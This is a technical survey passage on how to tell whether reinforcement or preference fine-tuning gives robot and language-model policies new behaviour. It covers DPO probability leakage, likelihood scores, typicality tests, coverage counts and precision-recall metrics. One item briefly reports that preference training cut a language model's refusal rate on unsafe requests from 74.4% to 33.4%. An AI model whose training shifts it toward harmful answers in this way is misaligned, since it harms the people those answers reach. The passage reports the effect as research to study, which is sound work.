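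The policy that grips from above is still a reweighted π0. The formula produces it if the grip from above earns much more reward than the other two actions, though no person supplied such a reward. The formula therefore permits the leak whenever π0 gives the grip from above some probability. The policy also violates the mode-selection claim at a threshold of 2%, since π0 gives that grip a probability of 1%.

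*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three actions. π0 takes each of the first two half the time and never takes the third, and the data contain a single preference for one of the first two over the other. The DPO loss for that pair depends only on the ratio of the rejected action's probability to the preferred one's, so it reaches its minimum when the rejected action has probability zero, however the other two actions share the rest. A policy that takes the preferred action with probability 0.1 and the third with probability 0.9 therefore minimises the loss. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty cannot produce this policy.

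Disagreement among labels can have the same effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) considers two labels, one preferring action 1 to action 2 and the other the reverse. If π0 takes the two actions equally often, any policy that also takes them equally often minimises the loss, even one that almost always takes a third action. The paper's general proof is adapted from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which is about learning from preferences without reinforcement learning.

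The problem remains even when the labels are consistent. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) analyses the case where no output appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each output's probability independently. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected outputs' probabilities go to zero and the preferred outputs keep some probability, however little. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to outputs absent from the data. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but does not prevent it.

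These proofs establish that probability can leak, but not that training will make it do so. Where it goes in practice depends on the network and the optimiser, and several experiments have measured this:

- Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. For one response that the preference data did not cover, direct preference optimisation raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23.
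- Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used a small decision tree with three actions at each branch, which is closer to a behaviour policy because a run consists of several choices. They trained on a single comparison between two trajectories. Direct preference optimisation and two related losses all moved substantial probability to trajectories outside the pair, while both trajectories in the pair became less likely.
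- Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the effect in language models. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

The problem is still current: *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for direct methods.

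Some of this evidence fits the selection view better than it first seems to. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a single training step and finds that probability tends to move to outputs that were already likely before preference training. This makes an existing mode more common. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' artificial problem, the response that gained probability had started at 11%. To produce a new mode, training would have to move probability to outputs that π0 almost never produced.

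A fall in the preferred output's probability also doesn't show that something new has replaced it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that the base model π0 has often already been trained on the preferred outputs. The average log-probability ratio of those outputs, log(π/π0), is then approximately −KL(π0||π), which must fall as the fine-tuned model π moves away from π0. In their summarisation experiments, quality at first improved as the ratio fell, and declined only later.

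For robots, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) applies direct preference optimisation to a cloned diffusion policy and adds a forward KL term to avoid actions outside the data. The term penalises the policy for losing demonstrated behaviour, which leaves less probability for other actions. Including this safeguard implies that actions outside the data are considered a real risk, but it does not show how often they occur.

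### Reaching states beyond the demonstrations

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared cloning with reinforcement learning on a simulated arm that puts objects on a plate. One copy of a vision-language-action model learned to imitate 16,000 trajectories from a motion planner, a program that calculates efficient paths. Another copy was trained on 140 demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in the stated objective.

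In a plot of the trajectories encountered in training, the cloned policy stays close to the planner's paths. The reinforcement-learning trajectories cover more of the workspace and a wider range of gripper angles. Liu and colleagues think this wider coverage is the main reason the reinforcement-learning policy handles unfamiliar positions better.

The difference was largest when something unexpected happened. When the object jumped to a new place at the fifth step, the reinforcement-learning policy succeeded 74.5% of the time, against 28.6% for the cloned policy. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the success rates were 79.7% and 33.9%. The reinforcement-learning policy also recovered from failed grasps, while the cloned policy continued as if the grasp had succeeded, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no such failures.

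These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning took the policy into states the planner's data did not cover and taught it to act well there, but weaker evidence of a new mode of behaviour. Going back for an object may be the familiar grasp applied in a new place, and the model's earlier training on other robot data may have included recoveries. The plot also shows trajectories from training, when the policy was exploring at random, so some of the spread may come from failed attempts that the final policy no longer makes.

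The comparison also omits π0, the policy that reinforcement learning started from. π0 had learned from 140 demonstrations, some produced by another robot policy instead of the planner, so its rollouts may already have been more scattered than those of a policy cloned from 16,000 planned paths. Plotting π0's rollouts beside the later trajectories would show how much of the wider coverage came from reinforcement learning.

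## Could the pretrained policy have produced it? Likelihood under the base policy

A sample of the base policy's rollouts can easily miss a rare behaviour, such as the push in Li, Zuo and colleagues' can task. Likelihood scoring avoids this problem. Researchers record what the fine-tuned policy π does, then calculate the probability that the base policy π0 gives to the same actions. They can do this even for behaviour that π0 would produce once in a billion runs, but it is harder to decide from that probability whether π has left the pretrained distribution.

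### Scoring a rollout and setting a threshold

The researchers first run π and record every observation and action. They then feed each recorded observation to π0 and read off the log-probability it gives to the recorded action. Adding these up gives the score of the rollout:

S(τ) = Σ log π0(a_t | s_t).

The sum leaves out the randomness of the environment, which no policy controls. If the environment is deterministic and every run starts in the same state, S(τ) is the log probability that π0 would produce exactly this trajectory. Long runs score lower than short ones because each discrete action adds a number that is zero or negative. Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths comparable, but the average does not show how improbability builds up over a run.

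A raw score means little by itself, as a famous move in the game of Go shows. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. According to Google's announcement, *AlphaGo*, the developers first trained the program to imitate people, using 30 million moves from expert games, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then improved it through self-play. In Google's report on the match, the developers put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000, a log-probability of −9.2. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, the professional player Fan Hui attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations.

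The match report gives the same one in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which a human did play. Individually rare moves can also be common as a group. If 200 of the legal moves in a position each have a probability of one in 10,000, people will play one of them 2% of the time. We would need the scores of many other human moves to know how unusual −9.2 is. Google DeepMind (2026) presents move 37 as evidence that AlphaGo could "go beyond mimicking human experts", but the probability alone doesn't establish this. AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations to choose its moves, so we can't tell from move 37 what self-play alone did to the policy.

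The natural comparison for a behaviour policy π is a fresh set of rollouts from π0, scored in the same way. Any demonstrations used instead should be ones π0 did not train on, because a network tends to score its training examples too highly. Even then, the comparison tests whether π has left the demonstration data rather than π0's usual behaviour.

Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, show how to turn such a comparison into a threshold. Their system corrects a robot's proposed actions when they look unlike an expert's. It scores n held-out expert examples in advance, then gives each new action the value

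p = (1 + number of reference examples at least as unusual) / (n + 1).

Suppose we apply the same formula to 999 rollouts of π0, and nine of them are at least as unusual as a given rollout of π. Then p is 10/1,000, or 1%. If we flag every rollout with p at or below 1%, we will also flag about 1% of π0's future rollouts. One flagged rollout is therefore weak evidence, but 300 flagged rollouts out of 1,000 would show that π behaves differently from π0.

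A score can also be unusual because it is too high. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, π0 presses one button with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. A typical run contains about ten of the rarer presses and scores −32.5. A run with none scores −10.5, the highest possible, but π0 produces such a run only about once in 38,000. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests how far a batch's average score lies from the model's usual average in either direction, with a threshold set by repeatedly resampling batches from held-out data.

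Some influential studies of language models check only for low likelihood under the base model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) generated 16 answers to each of two competition mathematics problems from a base model and from its fine-tuned version. It calculated each answer's perplexity under the base model, which is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token. The fine-tuned model's answers fell in the lower, more probable part of the base model's own range. The paper concludes that all the fine-tuned model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning increasingly produced answers with low perplexity. *SAGE* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that new ways of reasoning appear as outliers with high perplexity.

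π0 almost never produces the run without any rare button presses, even though that run has low perplexity. Low perplexity suggests that the base model can easily predict each token, but it doesn't show that the model is likely to produce the whole run. Two problems with 16 answers each are also too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths.

### Exact scores, integrals and stand-ins

Some policies write each action as a string of discrete tokens. The probability of an action is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the observation and the preceding tokens, so researchers can calculate the log-probability exactly by adding up numbers that the network already outputs. They have to use the sampling temperature at which π0 would run. Under greedy sampling, every action except the most probable one has a probability of zero.

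Diffusion and flow policies do not output such numbers. A flow policy moves Gaussian noise z along a learned velocity field v until it becomes an action a, and an exact score requires tracking the density along that path, as *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) points out. Researchers run the flow backwards to find z and keep track of how the flow stretched or squeezed the space along the way:

log π0(a | s) = log N(z) − ∫ div v(x_t, t) dt.

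Here N(z) is the density of the noise, and the integral runs along the path from noise to action. The divergence, div v, is positive where neighbouring paths spread apart, and this spreading lowers the density. For example, a flow that shrinks one-dimensional noise to a tenth of its size makes the density ten times higher. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that diffusion models have an equivalent description as flows, so a diffusion policy can use the same formula.

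The integral takes a lot of computation to calculate exactly. Policies often produce a chunk of several actions at once, and a chunk of eight actions for a two-armed robot may contain 112 numbers. The exact calculation then requires 112 derivatives at every step along the path.

The training loss can stand in for the likelihood and takes less compute. The researcher mixes the recorded action with random noise, has the network predict the noise or the direction of the flow, and measures the squared error. The loss is the average of this error over many noise levels and random draws. If the noise levels are weighted suitably, minus the loss is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so a small loss suggests a probable action. But the gap between the bound and the true value is unknown and can differ from one action to another.

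Robot systems already use such stand-ins to detect trouble. In *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025), a robot hand samples several trajectories from its current state, averages a denoising score over them, and begins a recovery movement if the average falls below a threshold. Sun and colleagues compute a faster score by estimating the noise behind an action with one backward step and taking its squared length. This omits the integral, and their test flags only large values. For a chunk of 28 numbers, real Gaussian noise has a squared length of about 28, so a value near zero would also be very unusual, but the test would not flag it.

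### RoboFFT: small errors, poor ranking

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFFT*, tested how well the training loss can replace a likelihood. Their method fine-tunes flow and diffusion policies with a version of PPO, which needs to know how much more probable each action has become since the last round of training. They estimate this ratio as

exp(α[L_old(a) − L_new(a)]),

where L_old and L_new are the losses of the previous and current networks on the same action, and α adjusts the scale.

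They checked the estimate while fine-tuning a flow policy on Square, a simulated task in which an arm fits a square nut over a peg. At each iteration they checked, they compared the estimated ratios for 2,048 action chunks with a closed-form reference. Late in training, the relative error was below 5% for at least 90% of the chunks. But the Spearman rank correlation, which compares only how the two measures order the chunks, stayed at about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean no relation. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that they put two random chunks in the same order only about 57% of the time.

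Both results can be true because most of the true ratios were probably close to 1. If three actions have reference ratios of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 and the stand-in gives 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, every error is about 2% or less but the order is reversed. Li, Hu and colleagues warn that small errors do not guarantee a good ranking in this situation.

These errors don't necessarily harm fine-tuning, and the method did raise success rates. But they matter if a researcher sorts π's rollouts by stand-in likelihood and labels the lowest tenth as new. If the true likelihoods are close together, the errors may make the choice of rollouts nearly arbitrary.

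The figure of 0.2 does not directly apply to comparisons with π0 because it comes from successive versions of one policy, which differ only slightly. An extensively fine-tuned policy may take actions whose log-likelihoods under π0 differ by tens of units, and a stand-in could still rank actions correctly when the differences are that large. The reference is also imperfect because it gives the probability of one path to the action, not the total over all paths. It adds noise to the flow so that each small step along the path has a known Gaussian probability.

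In another respect, ranking actions under π0 is harder than the task in this experiment. The loss and the likelihood are related through an unknown constant that may depend on the action. This constant cancels in RoboFFT, which compares two networks on the same action, but not when a researcher compares two different actions under π0.

Researchers could check a stand-in for the likelihood by calculating the full integral for a few hundred actions and comparing how the two methods rank them. They could also reduce random error by averaging over more draws of noise. Li, Hu and colleagues used two draws per action for the flow policy on Square, where further draws improved training little. They used 16 for their diffusion policies, whose loss can be noisier. A researcher who scores a finished policy once can use many more.

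### Equal scores, different destinations

Even with exact likelihoods, a large change can go undetected. Suppose π0 steps left or right with equal probability, 50 times in a row. Every possible sequence then has the same log-likelihood under π0, 50·ln 0.5 ≈ −34.7. If the fine-tuned policy π always steps right, its single trajectory also scores −34.7, so no threshold on this score can distinguish it from a rollout of π0.

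Yet the fine-tuned policy π ends 50 steps to the right of its starting point. π0 ends at the starting point on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1 steps, so π finishes about seven standard deviations from π0's average.

The score gives the probability of one sequence and ignores how many other sequences lead to the same outcome. About 126 trillion sequences end at zero, and together they account for 11% of π0's runs. Only one sequence ends at +50, and π0 produces it about once in 10^15 runs. If a mode is defined by where a run ends, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end there.

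A formula that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work shows why the scores match. When π0 scores its own rollouts exactly, the formula reduces to

average score of π0's rollouts − average score of π's rollouts = KL(π||π0) + H(π) − H(π0).

H is the entropy of a policy's rollouts. In the walk, the KL divergence is 34.7, H(π) is zero and H(π0) is 34.7, so the difference in score between π's rollouts and π0's own is zero. Moving away from π0 lowers π's score, and losing variety raises it by the same amount. Fine-tuning often makes a policy less varied, so these effects are likely to partly cancel in practice. If entropy falls by more than the KL divergence, π's rollouts score higher than π0's own.

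The two-sided test of Nalisnick and colleagues fails here too, and they acknowledge that it can miss a distribution whose typical samples all lie among the model's own. Another option is to score each rollout under both policies and take the log-likelihood ratio, log π(τ) − log π0(τ), whose average over π's rollouts is the KL divergence. This detects the change but not what kind of change it is:

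| Policy | Score under π0 | Log-likelihood ratio against π0 | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy π0 | −34.7 | 0 | 0 on average |
| π that always steps right | −34.7 | 34.7 | +50 |
| π that alternates right and left | −34.7 | 34.7 | 0 |

The alternating policy produces only one of π0's many paths that end near the start. Its ratio is the same as that of the policy that walks far away.

Language-model agents show a similar contrast between single actions and whole runs. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Under the base model, the fine-tuned agent's actions had an average negative log-likelihood of 12.20, against 10.25 for the base model's own actions, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. But over 20 actions, a gap of 1.95 per action adds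 up to 39, which makes the fine-tuned agent's whole sequence about 10^17 times less probable under the base model than the base model's own.

Zhu and colleagues also added up the log-likelihood ratio over complete runs, which came to about 228 for the fine-tuned agent's successful runs and 26 for the base model's. They suggest that reinforcement learning made the agent better at combining plausible actions into long sequences that the base model could not reliably produce.

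That interpretation is reasonable, but the log-ratio of 228 does not measure how new the agent's strategy was, because it covers the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. A change in wording contributes to it even if the plan is the same. Over 10,000 tokens, an average log-ratio of only 0.023 per token would add up to about 228.

### Densities depend on the choice of coordinates

With continuous actions, π0 gives each action a probability density, which depends on how researchers record the action. Suppose π0 chooses a grip force a, as a fraction of the maximum, with density 2(1 − a). A force of 0.2 has density 1.6 and a force of 0.6 has density 0.8, so the gentler grip looks twice as likely. Recording the logarithm of the force instead multiplies each density by a. The values become 0.32 and 0.48, so the firmer grip looks more likely even though the policy has not changed.

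Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this problem remains even when a model has learned the true density perfectly. Under weak conditions, some reversible change of coordinates makes the distribution uniform, so every point has the same density. Neither a low-density threshold nor a typicality test can then distinguish any point from the rest. Other changes of coordinates can rank chosen points by density in almost any order. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes a transformation that moves the anomalies to where ordinary data are dense, so a search for low density misses them.

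For robots, the choice might be between joint angles and hand positions, or between positions and speeds. Even a change of units matters if the threshold is a fixed density, as in Rho and colleagues' definition of effective support. Recording 28 lengths in millimetres instead of centimetres divides every density by 10^28, which could put all of π0's behaviour outside its own effective support. Calibrating the threshold against π0's rollouts corrects for a change of units, because all scores shift by the same amount, but not for changes that stretch some regions more than others.

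The ratio of π's density to π0's does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But the ratio still does not distinguish between the policy that alternates and the one that walks away. Policies with discrete tokens have probabilities instead of densities, although these still depend on which actions share a token.

### High scores for unfamiliar inputs

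The first clear evidence that a learned density can rate unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones came from image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow-based model on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored pictures of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher likelihood, the house numbers averaged 2.389 and unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the model assigned the house numbers a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher per image. Two other types of generative model gave the same result. A model trained on house numbers did not give photographs higher likelihoods.

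One of several explanations offered since is image complexity. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images tend to score higher and proposed adjusting the score for complexity. The typicality test caught several of the original failures because it also flags scores that are too high. The problem also affects diffusion models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) found that a bound on the likelihood was again higher for images of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images.

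Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can give an input a high density and still never generate it. Probability is roughly density multiplied by volume, so a very dense region can contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. In one of their examples, a model places a tiny share of its probability, δ, in a cluster that is narrow in one more direction than the main cluster. The small cluster has the higher peak density if its width in that direction is less than δ times the main cluster's. If δ is one in 10,000 and the main cluster is 1 cm wide, the small one must be narrower than a thousandth of a millimetre. Their method therefore treats an input as familiar only if its density is high and the surrounding region is not unusually thin.

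Kim and Yoon add noise to each image before scoring it, with more noise for images that look less like the training data. This put the scores in the expected order across ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when the model received only the noise, which suggests that the scores depended more on entropy than on what the pictures showed.

These experiments don't show how often robot policies have the same problem. Action chunks contain far fewer numbers than images, and the policy scores them given a particular observation. A very smooth movement, or no movement at all, might be the closest counterpart to a simple image, and it could score highly even if π0 almost never produces it.

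The evidence from robots is more encouraging when researchers compare whole datasets. In *FlowEval*, Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues (2026) used a variant of the training loss to score successful demonstrations under four families of pretrained robot models. Demonstrations from settings absent from pretraining produced significantly larger errors than those from familiar settings. In the one public dataset that allowed this comparison, new demonstrations from a familiar setting scored like those used in pretraining, so the models had not simply memorised their training examples.

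Zhang and colleagues expected the difference to appear across whole sets of demonstrations, because a single trajectory's score may be noisy. The unfamiliar datasets also differed in their tasks and surroundings, so the loss may have risen because of what the robot saw rather than how it moved. A fine-tuned policy usually works in the same scene as π0, so the loss would have to detect a change in behaviour alone.

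## Does the policy go anywhere new? State-action coverage

A likelihood score gives the same result for a policy that walks 50 steps to the right and one that steps back and forth near its starting point, but they are easy to tell apart from a record of where each one goes. In 1,000 runs, the random walker π0 would seldom get more than about 25 steps to the right of its start. About half the positions the rightward policy visits would therefore be new, while the alternating policy would stay in positions π0 visits often.

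### Counting visited cells

The simplest measure of coverage divides states and actions into cells, such as 2 cm cubes of gripper position combined with a few directions of movement. Researchers list every cell that π0's rollouts or the demonstrations visit. They then run π from the same starting scenes and calculate

new share = π's visits to unlisted cells / all of π's visits.

A high new share indicates new behaviour. Lost behaviour can be detected by reversing the calculation to get the lost share, which is the share of π0's visits in cells that π never enters. The cup-clearing arm that lost its right-hand grip has a new share of zero and a lost share of 50%, both measured over grips. The arm that gained a grip from above has a new share of 5% and a lost share of zero.

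Offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset, has a related measure called SACo. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as the number of unique state-action pairs in a dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size from the same environment. SACo measures how many different pairs a policy visits, not whether they are new. If π0 visits 500 pairs and π visits 500 different ones, π's SACo relative to π0 is 1, the same as if nothing had changed. Across the study's 150 datasets, expert behaviour had low SACo on average and random behaviour had high SACo. Fine-tuning could therefore lower a policy's SACo even as the policy visits pairs that π0 never did.

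Counting unique state-action pairs is also of little use when states and actions are continuous, because two measured positions almost never match exactly. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) instead used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to divide data from simulated legged robots into clusters. This works for comparing how evenly datasets spread out, but it can miss new behaviour. K-means assigns every point to its nearest cluster, however far away, so if researchers fit the clusters to π0's visits alone, none of π's visits can count as new.

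### The noise floor and the size of the cells

Even π0 would look partly new if researchers ran it again, because no finite sample contains everything it does. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates how much would look new. Suppose researchers sort 1,000 base rollouts into cells by where the arm puts down the cup, and 40 rollouts are alone in their cells. The estimated share of further base rollouts that would land in cells that were empty is then 40/1,000, or 4%.

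To see why, we can set aside one of the 1,000 rollouts and treat it as new. It lands in a cell that the other 999 missed only if it was alone in its cell, as 40 of the 1,000 were. So if 4% of π's rollouts land in unseen cells, that is not evidence that fine-tuning had an effect. Chance can easily move the result by a percentage point with samples of this size, so 5% would also be unremarkable, but 10% would be notable.

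The estimate assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a rollout are not independent. If one base rollout spends two steps in each of 25 cells that no other base rollout enters, none of those cells has exactly one visit, so a count of single visits would miss all 25. A safer way to find the floor for visits is to calculate, for each base rollout, the share of its visits in cells that no other base rollout entered, and then average those shares.

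The floor depends heavily on cell size. Suppose π0 puts the cup at a random point in a 30 cm square on a 40 cm table, and fine-tuning shifts that square 5 cm to the right. One sixth of π's placements, about 17%, are then in places where π0 never puts a cup. With 1,000 base rollouts on record, a count would on average find the following:

| Side of each cell | Cells within π0's reach | Further π0 rollouts in unseen cells | π rollouts in unseen cells |
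|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 cm | 9 | 0% | 17% |
| 2 cm | 225 | 1% | 18% |
| 1 cm | 900 | 33% | 44% |
| 1 mm | 90,000 | 99% | 99% |

With one large cell, the shift disappears. With 1 mm cells, 99% of π's placements look new, but so do 99% of π0's own.

The number of cells grows quickly as actions contain more numbers. The model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned divides each number in an action into 256 equal bins. π0 will have used most bins for any single number many times, but six numbers together have about 280 trillion possible combinations of bins. If researchers used these combinations as cells, almost every action of either policy would count as new.

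### Nearest neighbours, precision and recall

For data with many dimensions, researchers can use distances instead of cells. They convert each observation or state-action pair into a list of features and calculate its average distance to the k nearest reference samples. A large distance suggests new behaviour. *BEACON* (2026), a method for training robot policies on data from several sources, divides this distance by the average nearest-neighbour distance within the reference set, excluding each sample's match with itself. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a value of 3 means the sample is three times as far from its neighbours as reference samples are from theirs on average.

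Other scores come from image generation, where they compare generated images with real ones. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) draw a sphere around each real image's features, just large enough to reach its kth nearest neighbour among the real images, usually with k = 3. The same method can compare policies if π0's samples replace the real images and π's samples replace the generated ones. Precision is then the share of π's samples that fall inside at least one of π0's spheres. Recall is the share of π0's samples that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around π's samples.

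*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposed density and coverage as replacements, which both use only the spheres around the reference samples.

| Score | What it measures | After a gain | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of π's samples inside any of π0's spheres | Falls | Little change |
| Density | Average number of π0's spheres around each of π's samples, divided by k | Falls | May rise |
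| Recall | Share of π0's samples inside any of π's spheres | Little change | Falls |
| Coverage | Share of π0's spheres that contain any of π's samples | Little change | Falls |

These scores have noise floors too. When Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was only 0.68 and recall 0.67. A naive reading of that precision would be that 32% of the second sample was new. Density and coverage were much closer to 1, at 1.06 and 0.97.

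For identical distributions, expected coverage depends only on k and the two sample sizes. With equal, large samples it is about 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.97 at k = 5. With 1,000 samples of π0 and 100 of π, it drops to 0.38 at the same k, which would look like a severe loss of behaviour even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

Precision can also miss new behaviour. An isolated base sample gets a very large sphere because its neighbours are far away, so one base rollout in which the arm flailed could make many new movements look familiar. Density reduces this problem, but high scores in crowded regions can hide new behaviour elsewhere. If 90% of π's samples are in crowded regions and score 1.2 each, density is still a normal-looking 1.08 even when the other 10% lie outside every sphere.

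*Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) finds that, in high dimensions, precision and recall respond differently to equivalent changes unless the number of samples grows at least exponentially with the dimension. Suppose π0's features follow a standard Gaussian in 64 dimensions and π always produces the average. With 1,000 base samples, the average lies about 8 units from a typical sample, whose third-nearest neighbour is about 9 units away. π's output therefore falls inside most of the spheres and gets perfect precision, although π0 practically never produces anything so close to the average.

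Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran simple tests on six pairs of such scores and concluded that none is suitable for judging a model in absolute terms. All of the scores changed with sample size, many of them even at around 10,000 samples. Researchers using them on policies should therefore score π's rollouts against a reference set of π0's rollouts, score an equally large fresh set of π0's rollouts against the same reference, and use only the difference between the two results to assess the effect of fine-tuning.

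### Which features to measure

A fresh set of base rollouts corrects for sample size but not for a poor choice of features. Every score that Räisä and colleagues tested failed to detect a large difference in one feature when many others had identical distributions. Suppose a robot's state has 64 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two base samples are typically 11.3 units apart. If π lifts a cube five standard deviations higher and changes nothing else, its samples are about 12.4 units from π0's, only 9% farther. Compared on height alone, the two policies would have almost no overlap.

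Coverage measured over actions can also differ from coverage measured over positions. *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made frozen robot policies run faster or slower by changing the length of their steps. The robot's observations changed little on straight stretches but substantially where the path turned. Counting action cells could mark the longer steps as new everywhere, while counting hand positions would show little change on the straight stretches.

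Conversely, small differences in action can add up and lead a policy to different states. In *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026) selected varied policies from a large random pool. They report that selecting for novelty in actions often discarded rare, high-performing behaviours, and that selecting by the states each policy visited kept more of them.

For robots that work from camera images, the choice of network layer can reverse the result. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) measured how far a base policy's rollouts strayed from its training data and used that distance to predict which rollouts would fail. It reports the chance that a failed rollout is farther from the training data than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a set of simulated tasks, this was 0.82 with features from the policy's image encoder, but 0.31 with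 features taken after the language model had processed the same images. With the later features, failed rollouts were usually closer to the training data than successful ones. The rollouts, training data and distance formula were the same in both cases.

Predicting failure differs from detecting new behaviour because, as O'Mahoney and Havoutis note, a successful recovery may also go outside the training data. Even the best features scored lower, at 0.66, when the robot handled a pen lid, because the typical failure was a correct grasp that slipped, which is hard to see in an image.

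Learned measures of unfamiliarity also give conflicting results. McInroe, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of networks on one dataset and used the disagreement within each group to rank 2,500 transitions from an expert. For a simulated hopping robot, the rankings from networks that estimate value and networks that choose actions had a correlation of −0.67, so the transitions ranked most unfamiliar by one group tended to be ranked most familiar by the other.

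A distance that combines several features still depends on how they are weighted. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) measures the distance between a robot's situation and its demonstrations as a weighted sum of differences in images, robot state, instruction, time and recent history. With a large weight on time, a familiar movement made ten seconds late could look new. If the features come from the policy's own network, fine-tuning may change them. BEACON recalculates its distances during training for this reason, but a comparison of π with π0 should compute the features for both with the same fixed network.

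### Demonstrations or base rollouts

If the reference set is the demonstrations, some of π0's behaviour will count as new, because a cloned policy makes mistakes that take it away from the data. If it is π0's rollouts, a demonstrated behaviour that cloning failed to reproduce may count as new when π performs it. Visits that are new relative to both sets, at a rate above the noise floor, are better evidence that fine-tuning added something. Even these may be ordinary for the demonstrator, because small datasets miss some of what the demonstrator does, a problem that Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues analyse.

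The reference set also has to stay fixed. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes a monitoring tool for shop robots that classifies states as familiar, mildly unusual or very unusual, with thresholds based on the distances found in the training data. After each stage of training, it compares the robot's states with the current policy's data. This is sensible for spotting trouble during operation, but if the latest data contain a behaviour that π0 lacked, the tool will classify that behaviour as familiar.

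### Little evidence from fine-tuned robots

Researchers seem to have rarely used these scores on fine-tuned robot policies. Liu and colleagues, for example, show a wider workspace in their plot but give no coverage score for it.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, also rely on a plot. They trained a small specialist network to take over from a large robot model during the delicate part of a peg-insertion task, then fine-tuned the large model on ten of the resulting trajectories. The plot shows the specialist's and the fine-tuned model's observations compressed into a few dimensions, with a shaded region for each policy that holds 95% of its data. The regions overlap, but the fine-tuned model's observations extend beyond the specialist's.

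This is weak evidence of new behaviour. The specialist's shaded region is drawn to exclude about 5% of its own observations, and the plot does not show the large model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model also succeeded in only 18 of 30 trials, while the specialist's takeovers always succeeded. Jiang and colleagues think the model's own actions led it away from the recorded trajectories into states where it had few examples of how to recover. Much of the extra coverage may therefore be mistakes, and counting only successful rollouts would help to separate those from useful new behaviour.

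### Familiar steps in a new order

A policy can produce a new sequence of actions without visiting any new cells. Suppose an arm clears ten cups in turn, and π0 picks one of five grips at random for each cup, while π always grips from above. In 1,000 base rollouts, π0 grips each cup from above about 200 times, so the new share is zero, even though π0 would almost never grip all ten cups from above in one rollout.

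*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes coverage of state-action pairs from coverage of whole trajectories. In the example, π is five times as likely as π0 to use the grip from above on any one cup, and 5^10 times as likely to use it on all ten cups.

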